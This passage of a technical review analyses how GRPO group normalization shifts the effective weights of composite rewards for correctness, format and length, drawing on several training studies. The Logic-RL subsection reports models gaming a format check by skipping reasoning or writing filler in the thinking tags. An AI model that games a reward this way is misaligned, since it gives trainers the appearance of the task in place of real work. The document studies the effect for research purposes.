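Liu and colleagues extend the example to three rollouts with totals of 1, 1 and 1. All three advantages are zero, although the first two rollouts may have satisfied one term and the third the other. Here the information is lost in the sum, before any normalization, so Dr. GRPO gives zeros too. *BalCapRL* proves in general that all combinations of scores with the same weighted sum receive the same advantage when the trainer sums first and normalizes afterwards.

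Losing information by summing seems less damaging to me than losing it by dividing. If the developer wants to maximize a weighted sum, two answers with equal totals are equally good and should be treated equally. Unequal weights also break most of the ties, since with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the four kinds of answer score 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0. But unequal weights don't restore the magnitudes lost by dividing.

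Liu and colleagues test removing the division as a possible fix. Without it, a group with totals 0 and 1 gets advantages of ±0.5, while a group with totals 0 and 2 gets ±1. But in larger groups, they find that removing the division adds only a few distinct sets of advantages, while per-term normalization, their own remedy, adds many. This count measures how finely the advantages distinguish groups, and finer distinctions help only if they move the model in the right direction. Olaleye and colleagues show that per-term normalization has its own effective weight, $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$, where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the spread of term $k$ in that group, so it also departs from the weights in the configuration file.

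### Terms that stop varying

A term that gives every rollout in a group the same score has no effect on a GRPO update. *Goldilocks RL* proves this for a reward made of a correctness point plus some other term that has settled at a constant $C$. The constant raises the group's mean by $C$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so

$$\frac{(r + C) - (\bar r + C)}{\sigma} = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

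and the advantages are the same as for correctness alone. The proof assumes that the term has become constant for good, but the algebra works one group at a time.

This helps once format has saturated. If all eight answers have the right format, each gets the same 0.1, which normalization removes. The 0.9 weight on correctness also cancels, as described earlier, so the group trains correctness at full strength whatever weight the developer chose.

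Early in training, the same algebra favors format over correctness. When all eight answers are wrong, the correctness term is zero for all of them, so it has no effect on the normalized reward, and format trains at full strength.

When nearly all answers pass the format check, dividing by the group's standard deviation still strongly penalizes the few that fail. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and one also has the wrong format, that one gets an advantage of −2.65 under GRPO, compared with −0.0875 without the division. If format passes 99% of the time, about 8% of groups still contain a format error, and most of these contain no correct answer while correctness stays at 2%. GRPO therefore optimizes the easy term more thoroughly than Dr. GRPO would with a small weight. A developer may want exactly this from a format term, but it is a hazard with a length term that a guess can satisfy.

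### The theorem about spread

The best-known formal result on composite rewards under GRPO comes from Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*. Their Theorem 1 gives the correlation between one term $R_i$ and the advantage $A$. Here $R_i$ already includes its weight, $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total reward:

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}, \qquad X_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)$$

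The formula follows from the definition of the advantage $A$, which is the total reward shifted and divided by $\sigma$. The covariance of $A$ with $R_i$ is therefore the variance of $R_i$ plus the covariances of $R_i$ with the other terms, all divided by $\sigma$. Dividing this by the standard deviation of $R_i$ gives the formula for their correlation, since the standard deviation of $A$ is 1.

If the terms are uncorrelated, each term's correlation with the advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Ichihara and colleagues illustrate this with two random terms whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. The formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, and in their plot the advantage follows the second term almost entirely. They conclude that GRPO optimizes the terms with high variance and neglects the others.

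The theorem assumes an infinitely large group, so that each group's statistics equal the true ones. This excludes the groups that cause the most trouble in the running example, those with no correct answer, because a large enough group contains a correct answer even when the prompt's pass rate is 2%. In a real group of eight with no correct answer, format's correlation with the advantage is exactly 1.

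The theorem also doesn't depend on the division. Ichihara and colleagues prove the same formula for Dr. GRPO in an appendix, since dividing a quantity by a positive number doesn't change its correlation with anything. The theorem describes the effect of summing terms with different spreads. It doesn't explain the change from a 9:1 ratio to 1:1, which occurs only with the division.

The term with the higher correlation doesn't necessarily rise first, either. With the 0.9/0.1 weights and uniform pass rates of 2% and 30%, the weighted spreads are 0.126 for correctness and 0.046 for format. The formula gives correctness a correlation of 0.94 with the advantage and format only 0.34, yet the push on format is slightly larger, even without the division. The push is a covariance with the pass-or-fail score, and a correlation divides that covariance by the score's own spread. Because correct answers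 are rare, the spread for correctness is small, so the correlation greatly overstates the push on correctness.

### The bandit experiment

Ichihara and colleagues then test the idea on a multi-armed bandit, a toy problem in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") and receives a random reward. There are 50 arms. Each arm $k$ has a hidden quality $\mu_k$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and three rewards:

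- $R_1$ is $\mu_k$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 10.
- $R_2$ is $\mu_k$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, minus a tenth of $R_1$.
- $R_3$ is $\mu_k$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The simulation trained a small neural network to choose the arms, using groups of eight, 5,000 steps and five random seeds. The version with per-term normalization learned a better policy sooner than GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which failed to learn $R_2$ and $R_3$ or learned them slowly.

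This is a fair demonstration that a noisy term can obscure the others, but it provides little evidence about easy terms. Arm $k$ has mean rewards of $\mu_k$, $0.9\mu_k$ and $\mu_k$ on the three terms, so the same arm is best for all three and the learner never has to trade one reward against another. Learning is difficult because the arms' mean totals have a standard deviation of 2.9, while the noise in a single total has a standard deviation of about 9. Either of the other two rewards would have been a much better guide than $R_1$.

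For a learner that picks arms at random, the theorem's correlations with the advantage are about 0.97 for $R_1$, 0.30 for $R_3$ and −0.34 for $R_2$. The negative value comes from the noise in $R_1$, which enters $R_2$ with the opposite sign and doesn't depend on which arm the learner picked. Averaged over enough samples, all three rewards push towards the same arms, so the update doesn't work against $R_2$.

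They found a similar result in a second simulation, in which a two-jointed robot arm has to stay close to four targets. When they raised the standard deviation of the first reward to 2, GRPO's total reward fell from 1.29 to 1.14. The score on the first reward fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37, although according to the theorem, GRPO should favour it. These differences are about as large as the variation between seeds, so they are weak evidence, but they show no gain in learning from the larger spread.

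### High spread and easy terms

An exact format check, often called a low-variance reward, is low-variance only in the sense that it has no scoring noise. Its scores can still vary across the responses in a group, so the claim that GRPO favours the term with the highest spread need not conflict with the claim that it favours the easy term.

Early in training, format scores vary more within a group than correctness scores do, so the easy term has the larger spread until it nears saturation. Similarly, in the translation runs of Ichihara and colleagues, the readability score had a larger spread than the accuracy score throughout training and rose at the accuracy score's expense.

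When the spread is mostly noise, the term still makes up much of the advantage, but the model learns very little from it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise and points out that GRPO gives every prompt the same total variance when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the true differences are small and the noise is large, this division scales up the noise. The paper found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward came from a learned preference model, whose scores are dense and noisy. It made little difference for sparse rewards without noise.

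*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of models that act over several steps, reports that the unavoidable error in a prompt's normalized update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, other things being equal. A prompt whose rewards barely vary therefore gets a large and unreliable update.

With a composite reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation can produce a large update from a group that should have produced almost none. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and well formatted, and the reward includes a style score from a second model, with a weight of 0.1. If the style scores differ only by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total rewards have a standard deviation of 0.005. GRPO divides by this, which multiplies the differences between rewards by 200. The model then gets an update that is entirely noise but as large as one from a group split evenly between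 right and wrong answers.

A term's nominal weight, real spread and noise therefore matter separately. An easy term with an exact checker has plenty of real spread and no noise, so it accounts for much of the advantage and improves quickly. A hard term with a noisy grader has little real spread and a lot of noise, so it improves slowly.

### Correlated terms

The covariances in $X_i$ account for how one term can help or hinder another. Under the 0.9/0.1 reward without the division, the push on format is $0.1 \times 0.21 = 0.021$ if the terms are independent. If every correct answer also has the right format, as is usual when the grader reads only the text inside the answer tags, the covariance between the terms is 0.014. The correctness term then adds $0.9 \times 0.014$ to the push on format, which rises to 0.034, while the push on correctness rises only from 0.018 to 0.019. Positive correlation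 thus mostly helps the easy term, because the covariance is multiplied by 0.9 in the push on format and by only 0.1 in the push on correctness.

Olaleye and colleagues study how correlation between reward terms affects their weights when a trainer normalizes each term before taking the weighted sum. Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of correlations between the terms. In Proposition 1, they rewrite the normalized terms as uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original terms, and show that weighting the terms by $w$ is equivalent to weighting the components by $\Sigma^{1/2}w$. The weights stay the same if the terms are uncorrelated, but otherwise the variation that two terms share counts twice.

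In their tool-calling runs, accuracy had a weight of 1.0 and format 0.5, and their figures imply an average correlation of about 0.65 between the two. The weights on the uncorrelated components are then about 1.11 and 0.82, which reduces the ratio from 2:1 to roughly 1.4:1. With four terms, the shared variation accounted for 57% of the variance of the sum. Much of this correlation came from the reward's design, which set format, length and structure to zero whenever accuracy wasn't positive.

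Whether this is a distortion depends on what the developer meant by a weight. If the weights apply to the raw scores, Olaleye and colleagues say, correlation needs no correction, and GRPO follows the weights by summing before it normalizes. If the weights apply to the part of each term that is uncorrelated with the others, the 1.4:1 ratio is a mistake and the trainer should remove the correlations first. Olaleye and colleagues also mention a third reading, in which the weight fixes the covariance between a term and the final sum. This would require a different correction. Developers rarely say which they mean. Someone who gives a length term 0.3 probably hasn't thought about whether it should count for more when short answers also tend to be right.

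Correlation also changes the denominator, $\sigma(x)$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, so negative covariance makes $\sigma(x)$ smaller and the multiplier larger, as Hu and colleagues show. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) claim in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* that negative covariance can push $\sigma(x)$ towards zero and amplify noise into disproportionately large advantages.

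Arithmetic supports this only in a special case. Suppose correctness and format each have a weight of 0.5, and four answers are correct but unformatted while the other four are formatted but wrong. All eight score 0.5, so $\sigma(x)$ is zero. If a third term then adds only noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, GRPO divides by 0.01 and the advantages consist entirely of noise. If correctness and format were instead independent, with two answers for each of the four combinations, $\sigma(x)$ would be 0.354 and the noise would add only about 0.03 to a typical advantage.

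Even then, the advantages are no larger than usual, because GRPO scales them to a standard deviation of 1, and in a group of eight none can exceed 2.65 in absolute value. They are large only relative to the reward differences they represent.

Unequal weights make it harder for the denominator to get near zero, because it is never smaller than the difference between the two weighted standard deviations. For an evenly split group with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format, $\sigma(x)$ is 0.40 if correctness and format are perfectly opposed, 0.45 if they are independent and 0.50 if they coincide. The overlap between correctness and format matters even less early in training. In a group with one correct answer and four formatted ones, $\sigma(x)$ is 0.320 if the correct answer is formatted and 0.283 if it isn't, so the multiplier $1/\sigma(x)$ is 3.1 or 3.5. If no answer is correct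 and four are formatted, the multiplier is 20.

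## Controlled training runs with a format term

Results from real training runs that reward correctness and format are less uniform than the calculations. In some runs, a strict format rule hindered gains in correctness. In a tool-calling set-up that three research groups have used, the model learned correctness first and format last. Few of these experiments include a matching run without the format term, so they are better evidence of the order of learning than of how much the format term reduces correctness.

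### Passing the format check without reasoning

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each islander either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which from their statements. A program generated fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven islanders. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so the grader judges correctness without error. The model was prompted to reason inside thinking tags and give its conclusion inside answer tags.

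The reward was the sum of a format score and an answer score. Format earned +1 if it was correct and −1 if it wasn't. The answer earned +2 if it fully matched the solution, −1.5 if it didn't, and −2 if the grader couldn't find or read it. The grader checked the answer only if the format passed, so a response with a broken layout presumably scored −3 in total. A well-formatted wrong answer scored −0.5, and a well-formatted right one scored 3. Fixing the layout of a wrong answer was therefore worth 2.5 points, and solving the puzzle was worth another 3.5.

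Under the early version of the format rules, the model repeatedly found ways around the reasoning. It skipped the thinking and answered directly, put its reasoning inside the answer tags, or filled the thinking tags by repeating the question or writing "thinking process here". It also guessed repeatedly, added irrelevant text, and went back to thinking after it had answered. Xie and colleagues also list a failure that wasn't a trick, in which the model sometimes lost credit for a correct answer because it wrote the answer in a form that the program couldn't extract.

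Xie and colleagues responded by tightening the rules. Each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, the thinking section had to contain genuine reasoning, and the conclusion had to be readable and extractable. They call these rules "nearly unhackable", but their format check matches text patterns, and the paper doesn't explain how pattern matching can detect genuine reasoning. They also recommend ending the prompt with the opening thinking tag, which they found made the layout much easier for a base model (one not trained to follow instructions). This raises the format term's pass rate before training begins.

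Over 3,600 steps, average accuracy on puzzles with three to seven islanders rose from 17% to 91%. On puzzles with eight islanders, which the model never saw in training, it rose from 1% to 67%. The format term didn't stop the model from learning the hard term. But the paper plots accuracy and mean total reward, with no separate curve for format, and has no run without the format term, so we can't tell which term rose first or whether correctness would have risen faster alone. Xie and colleagues also used a modified REINFORCE++ instead of GRPO, so the effects of GRPO's group normalization may not apply here.

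How easily a model learns a format depends on its habits. Xie and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tended to write Python code blocks that broke the required format. They removed the system prompt and penalized some styles of markup, but the habit persisted, so they chose a different model.

### A strict penalty on base models

The most direct comparison of training with and without a format rule is in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, by Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), who trained ten base models with GRPO on school and competition mathematics, using about 8,000 problems and eight rollouts per problem. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the comparison, they added a rule that gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by not putting the final answer in a box.

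Under the format rule, Llama-3.1-8B's responses grew rapidly longer early in training while its accuracy stayed flat, and the training eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy and the length of its reasoning later fell. Without the rule, average accuracy over six sets of test problems rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen. Zeng and colleagues left the format term out of all their main runs.

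Their explanation is that many base models can't follow the format at first, so many correct answers get the penalty. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, one is correct but unboxed, two are wrong but boxed, and five are wrong and unboxed. If the penalty replaces the correctness score, the two boxed answers get a reward of 0 and the other six get −1. GRPO then gives the two boxed answers an advantage of +1.73 and the correct answer −0.58, the same as the five wrong, unboxed ones. If the penalty is added to the correctness score instead, the correct answer ties with the two boxed ones, and all three get an advantage of +1.29. With no format rule, only the correct answer would get a positive advantage.

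This penalty is harsher than the small bonus in the 0.9/0.1 reward, where a correct unformatted answer scores far above a wrong formatted one. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a strict penalty on models that can't yet follow the format, but it provides little evidence about a bonus worth a tenth of a point.

The decline of Qwen2.5-7B needs a different explanation, because that model followed the format from the start. The penalty may also discourage long reasoning. A response that hits the length limit is cut off before its boxed answer. It scores 0 under the plain reward, like any other wrong answer, but −1 under the format rule. The model can avoid that penalty by writing less, which matches the shorter reasoning that Zeng and colleagues saw. However, they didn't test this idea, and Llama's responses grew longer under the same rule, so it can't be the full explanation.

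This kind of collapse can also happen without a format rule. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B without one on problems that were too hard for it, its responses likewise grew longer with no gain in accuracy. In both cases few rollouts earned a positive reward, so a strict format rule may cause collapse partly by making rewards scarce.

The two papers seem to disagree about Qwen2.5-7B. Xie and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions under their strict layout and got nearly identical curves for accuracy and reward, with the instruction-tuned version slightly ahead. Zeng and colleagues saw the base version decline under their own strict layout. The two papers used different tasks, algorithms and penalty sizes. The strict layout may also have reduced accuracy on the puzzles, but there was no run without a format term for comparison, and the model's large improvement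 could have hidden the loss.

### Tool calling, where format came last

In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose external tools from a list and fill in their parameters. They used 4,000 examples with known correct calls and four rollouts per prompt. The reward adds a format score of 0 or 1 to a correctness score from −3 to 3. Both terms have a nominal weight of 1, but the correctness range is six times as wide. They note that earlier work commonly gave correctness the larger share of the reward, so that a model couldn't benefit from good formatting without learning the task.

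Researchers haven't settled on one reward design for tool calling. In September 2026, *MATCH* (2026) listed one system that gives a single all-or-nothing score, another that combines correctness with scores for format and tool misuse, and a third that changes how strictly it grades the parts of a call as training goes on.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes adjusting weights during training, repeated the set-up of Qian and colleagues with ordinary GRPO and plotted each term separately. Correctness rose sharply and levelled off around step 25 to 30, out of a little over 100. The format score stayed near zero until correctness had mostly stopped improving, then rose rapidly and levelled off much later.

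Format was not an easy term here because its pass rate started low. Liu and colleagues, who used the same data and reward, measured the untrained models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the full required format 4.74% of the time, and the 3B model did so 58.37% of the time. The curves from He and colleagues start near zero, which fits the smaller model.

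The formula from the theory section, points times $p(1-p)$, roughly estimates the push on each term at the start, before any division by the standard deviation. The table simplifies by treating correctness as all-or-nothing and using the models' starting accuracy on the leaderboard as the pass rate for correctness.

| Model and term | Starting pass rate | Points | Push at start | Push if both terms spanned one point |
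|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, format | 4.7% | 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 1.5B, correctness | 17.9% | 6 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 3B, format | 58.4% | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3B, correctness | 31.9% | 6 | 1.30 | 0.22 |

For the 1.5B model, the push on correctness is about 20 times the push on format. The larger range contributes a factor of 6 and the pass rates a factor of about 3.3, so correctness would probably have come first even with equal ranges. For the 3B model, the push on correctness is only about 5 times as large, all due to the larger range, so the two terms would start roughly level if the ranges were equal. If this account is right, format should lag much less on the 3B model.

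The correctness term also gives partial credit, so a response can raise it without being fully correct. Suppose the right response is one call with two parameters. A response with no usable call scores −3. Naming only the right tool brings the score to −1.5, adding the right parameter names brings it to 0, and filling in both values correctly brings it to 3. Naming the right tool is probably the simplest part of the task, yet it raises the score by more than the entire format point. Some of the fast early rise in correctness is likely partial credit.

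A plateau in the training score doesn't mean that the model mastered tool use. In experiments by He and colleagues, GRPO raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on the fourth version of the leaderboard only from 31.25% to 32.55%. On the third version, Liu and colleagues measured a rise from 17.88% to 30.18%, and Qian and colleagues measured one from 19.41% to 46.20%. Because the accuracy gains vary this much for the same model and nearly the same recipe, they are much less certain than the shape of the training curves.

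### What the division did for the format term

Liu and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model without dividing by the group's standard deviation. They ran each version five times for 100 steps and averaged the results.

| Version | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |

Without the division, format didn't merely fail to improve. It fell from nearly 5% to zero, while accuracy ended up almost the same.

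The division helped format here for the same reason that it harms correctness in the 0.9/0.1 example. When only one term varies within a group, the division gives the advantages the same spread, whichever term it is. If all four calls in a group earn the same correctness score and one has the right format, the advantages are +0.75 for that call and −0.25 for the others without the division, and +1.73 and −0.58 with it. If two calls score 3 on correctness and two score −3, the advantages are ±3 without the division and ±1 with it. The spread in the format group is about a seventh of the spread in the correctness group without the division, and the two are equal with it.

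This explains why the model learns format slowly without the division, but not why the format score falls to zero. A score of 0 or 1 with no division can train a model well when nothing else competes with it. At a pass rate of 4.74%, about 18% of groups of four contain both a pass and a failure. With 512 prompts per step, about 90 groups had some information about format at the beginning.

A fall requires the two terms to pull against each other. Without the division, the push on format is

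$$p(1-p)\,\big(1 + \Delta\big)$$

where $p$ is the format pass rate and $\Delta$ is the average correctness score of well-formatted answers minus that of the others. The 1 is the format point itself. The push turns negative when well-formatted answers score more than one point lower on correctness, and one point is only a sixth of the correctness range. A small model that isn't used to writing out its thoughts before a call could easily lose that much by doing so. If correctness spanned a single point, format could never lose in this way, since $\Delta$ couldn't fall below −1. Nobody has reported $\Delta$ for these runs, so this remains a conjecture, but anyone with the logged rollouts could check it.

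Once the pass rate falls far enough, it is hard to recover. When it is 1%, about 96% of groups of four have no variation in format, and a pass rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

Liu and colleagues blame the failure on instability, which they think removing the division can cause. Their training curves make general instability less likely, because only format failed. Without the division, the correctness reward ended higher than under ordinary GRPO and about as high as under their own method. However, removing the division makes the updates larger when scores span six points, and at the same learning rate this could have helped to wipe out a rare behaviour early on. Repeating the run with correctness rescaled to span one point would show whether scale is the cause.

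Qian and colleagues provide weaker evidence for the role of normalization. On the 3B model, GRPO raised the format score faster than PPO. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the two algorithms differ in more than normalization.

### Teaching the format beforehand

If format competes with correctness early in training, a natural remedy is to teach the format first, with supervised training on examples. Qian and colleagues did this with 400 examples and then ran GRPO with the same reward, in part to test the effect of starting from a model that had already learned the format. They compared the result with GRPO from the original model, using overall accuracy on the third version of the leaderboard.

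| Model | Untrained | GRPO from the original model | GRPO after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.41% | 46.20% | 40.93% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.04% | 52.98% | 46.42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.97% | 58.38% | 39.25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.09% | 44.10% | 42.54% |

The models that started from supervised training earned higher rewards during GRPO but did worse on the test in all four cases. The 7B model finished below its untrained score. Qian and colleagues suspect that the supervised examples made the models memorize.

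Zeng and colleagues found something similar in mathematics when they gave Mistral-Small-24B either 100 or 500 steps of supervised training on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Both versions started out more accurate than the model that had no supervised training but levelled off below it, and the gap was wider for the version with 500 steps.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of knowing the format, because the examples also teach a style of reasoning. Zeng and colleagues found that verification and enumeration of cases became rarer after supervised training. The lower scores may therefore have nothing to do with format, but they do show that removing the early competition in this way has its own drawback. Supplying the opening tag in the prompt, as Xie and colleagues recommend, raises the starting pass rate without changing how the model reasons.

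### Whether accuracy rises because answers become readable

Graders usually give no credit for an answer they can't find, so learning the format can raise a model's measured accuracy without improving its ability. When correctness and format appear to improve together, the model could have learned only the format. A run that rewards only format would measure this effect directly. The runs described here allow some indirect checks.

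In the puzzle experiments of Xie and colleagues, the starting model solved 49% of the puzzles with two islanders, so the grader could parse at least about half of its answers. If unparseable answers were equally common at every puzzle size, teaching the format could at most roughly double the model's accuracy. Accuracy on puzzles with seven islanders rose from 2% to 80% with training. Larger puzzles may lead to more badly formatted answers, but hardly enough to explain a fortyfold increase.

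Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-Small-24B with a reward for correctness only, then measured the share of competition problems that the original and trained models solved at least once in $k$ tries. The trained model led by 13 to 30 percentage points for values of $k$ up to 128. If the original model had known how to solve these problems but only sometimes written its answers readably, it would probably have produced at least one readable solution in 128 tries. The remaining gap therefore suggests a real gain in problem solving.

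Readability matters early in the training of base models. Zeng and colleagues report that these models often keep generating irrelevant text until they reach the length limit. Learning to stop would raise accuracy quickly even if reasoning didn't improve, so the first steep rise in a base model's accuracy is weak evidence that the hard term is improving.

In tool calling, Liu and colleagues come close to separating the two effects. Their run without the division reached 29.26% accuracy with no response in the full required format, while ordinary GRPO reached 30.18% accuracy and 76.33% correct format. Most of the accuracy gain evidently didn't depend on the format term. The test must have been able to read the calls without the complete layout, which also requires a thinking section. The models may still have learned to write calls that a program can parse, because the correctness term gives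 −3 to a response without a usable call. A separate format curve doesn't show that part of formatting because it is counted in the correctness score.

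## Controlled training runs with length, readability and keyword terms

Answer tags add a few tokens without changing the reasoning, but a length limit can remove tokens that the model needs to solve the problem. Terms that reward easy words or coverage of certain points can also conflict with accuracy. In most published runs with such terms, the easy term rises quickly. The loss of accuracy varies widely, and in some runs the reward weights account for it.

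### A 4,000-token limit in competition mathematics

Liu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The models were two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B. Each trained for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. Training cut off answers at 8,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000 and averaged results over 16 answers per question.

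On the 1.5B model, the length score neared its maximum early while correctness dipped, and correctness declined again late in the GRPO run. At about the same time as this later decline, the longest answer in each batch grew sharply, although the average length score stayed close to its maximum. With per-term normalization, the longest answers kept getting shorter.

The table gives percent accuracy for the untrained model, the model after GRPO and the model after per-term normalization, in that order. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

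| Model | MATH | AMC | Minerva | Olympiad Bench | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 84.3 / 83.6 / 86.2 | 62.0 / 64.5 / 69.0 | 38.4 / 43.5 / 44.0 | 44.1 / 44.3 / 46.6 | 29.8 / 23.1 / 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.6 / 94.1 / 93.9 | 82.9 / 83.8 / 84.0 | 49.8 / 53.2 / 53.8 | 58.2 / 60.2 / 59.7 | 55.4 / 50.2 / 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.6 / 93.9 / 93.9 | 84.5 / 85.2 / 84.3 | 50.7 / 52.4 / 51.9 | 65.7 / 66.8 / 67.5 | 63.7 / 54.6 / 56.9 |

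GRPO lowered AIME accuracy by 5 to 9 points for all three models. It raised accuracy for all three on AMC, Minerva and Olympiad Bench, by 0.2 to 5 points, and changed it by less than a point on MATH. The untrained models also wrote their longest answers on AIME, where 71% to 92% of answers ran past 4,000 tokens. GRPO cut that share to between 2% and 11%. The length term therefore seems to have hurt accuracy only where the models had been using the extra tokens productively.

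The AIME differences are somewhat uncertain. The 2024 exam has 30 questions and each figure rests on 480 answers, so sampling error alone could move the difference between two models by about 3 points. The drop for the 7B model is less than twice that, although the drop for Qwen3-4B is nearly three times as large. Liu and colleagues do not report run-to-run variation for these models. They also did not train a model on correctness alone with the same 8,000-token cap. Such training might have raised AIME accuracy, in which case the length term reduced it by more than the table suggests, or the cap might have lowered accuracy by itself.

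Starting pass rates don't explain why the length term rose so fast. The untrained 7B model kept 14% of its AIME answers within the length limit and got 55% of them right. Across all five tests, the two rates were 46% and 68%. The factor $p(1-p)$ is therefore about equal for the two terms across the five tests, and on AIME it is about twice as large for correctness. This comparison is rough because the training problems were different and the 8,000-token cap must have made some long answers wrong.

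A more likely reason is that the model can satisfy the length term on every problem by learning to stop sooner, whereas each hard problem needs its own solution. Nearly every group that contains both short and long answers therefore pushes the model toward shorter ones.

Dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rewards are all the same, may also have contributed. The configuration filters on the reward of the whole sequence. If that means the summed reward, a group of 16 wrong answers stayed in training as long as some were short and some long, and that group trained the model only on the length term.

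### The weight sweep

Liu and colleagues then repeated the 7B run with the weight on correctness fixed at 1 and the weight on length set to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Only the length weight changed between runs, so this is a direct test of whether nominal weights work. They report both correctness and length at every setting, for GRPO and for per-term normalization.

| Length weight | GRPO: AIME accuracy | GRPO: AIME answers over the limit | Per-term: AIME accuracy | Per-term: AIME answers over the limit |
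|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Even at a weight of 0.25, the only setting that clearly loosened the limit, GRPO achieved about 97% of the reduction it achieved at full weight. On the easier MATH questions, the share over the limit stayed between 0.1% and 0.6% at every setting, compared with 26% before training.

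Under GRPO, AIME accuracy rose by about one point with each cut in the weight. Each increase is well within sampling error, but the direction is the same every time. A developer who looked only at length would miss this small effect and conclude that the weight did nothing.

Liu and colleagues blame the gap in difficulty between the two terms, but part of the result is what the weights asked for. Suppose a long answer to some problem is right with probability $P_{\text{long}}$ and a short one with probability $P_{\text{short}}$. The long answer earns more on average only if

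$$P_{\text{long}} - P_{\text{short}} > w_{\text{length}}$$

At a weight of 1, going over the limit can never raise the expected reward. At 0.5, the extra tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 by more than 25. Average AIME accuracy fell by only about 5 points when nearly all the answers became short, so gains of 50 points on a problem are probably rare. A trainer that followed the weights perfectly would then also keep almost every answer under the limit at 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and would start to let some run over at 0.25. Halving the weight on length still leaves short answers with the higher expected reward on nearly every problem, though a developer may think of it as putting correctness first.

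Group normalization would also produce much the same outcome, because the length weight cancels in every group where all the answers are right or all are wrong. Testing weights much smaller than 0.25, the lowest in the sweep, could distinguish the two explanations. At 0.01, faithful optimization would allow a long answer wherever the extra length raises the chance of being correct by more than one percentage point, while GRPO would still strongly favor short answers in groups where only length varies.

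The sweep covers one model and one limit. The limit of 4,000 tokens is generous, because the untrained model already met it on 74% of its MATH answers, and a tighter limit would bring the terms into conflict more often. The results come from the end of training, so they don't show whether the length reward still rose first at the smaller weights. Each setting seems to have been run only once. Reshaping the reward affected length more than any of these weights did. When the reward gave the length point only for correct answers, 29% of GRPO's AIME answers ran over the limit even at a weight of 1.

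### Penalties on every token

A length threshold stops affecting the reward once an answer is short enough. Many developers instead subtract a small amount for every token, which always rewards a shorter answer. As a baseline, *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO on a reward of one point for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token.

| Step | GSM8K accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Average reward |
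|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems. The last column is calculated from the other two using the reward formula. In 50 steps, accuracy fell by a third while the reward rose by 42%. Accuracy also fell on three other sets of word problems, from 97.8% to 83.9% on the easiest and from 15.3% to 8.1% on the hardest.

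The model's behavior was consistent with the reward's weights. Each token lost 0.005 points and a correct answer earned one point, so one correct answer offset 200 tokens. The average starting answer lost 0.39 points to its length. Cutting 49 tokens raised the reward by 0.245 points, while the lost accuracy lowered it by only 0.183. On the hardest problems, which the model solved 15% of the time using 97 tokens, guessing immediately would have scored better on average than trying to solve them.

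The run is weak evidence about length penalties in general. It used one coefficient on one small model, had no matching run without the penalty, and was a competing baseline for the paper's own method of compressing reasoning.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (early 2026) also reports that adding a length penalty to correctness often lowers performance. One of the two causes it names is a mismatch between difficulty and penalty. This fits the arithmetic above, since the same penalty per token takes little from the reward on an easy problem and too much on a hard one. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a model-dependent threshold below which accuracy "collapses sharply", and proposes a penalty that is gentler on long answers.

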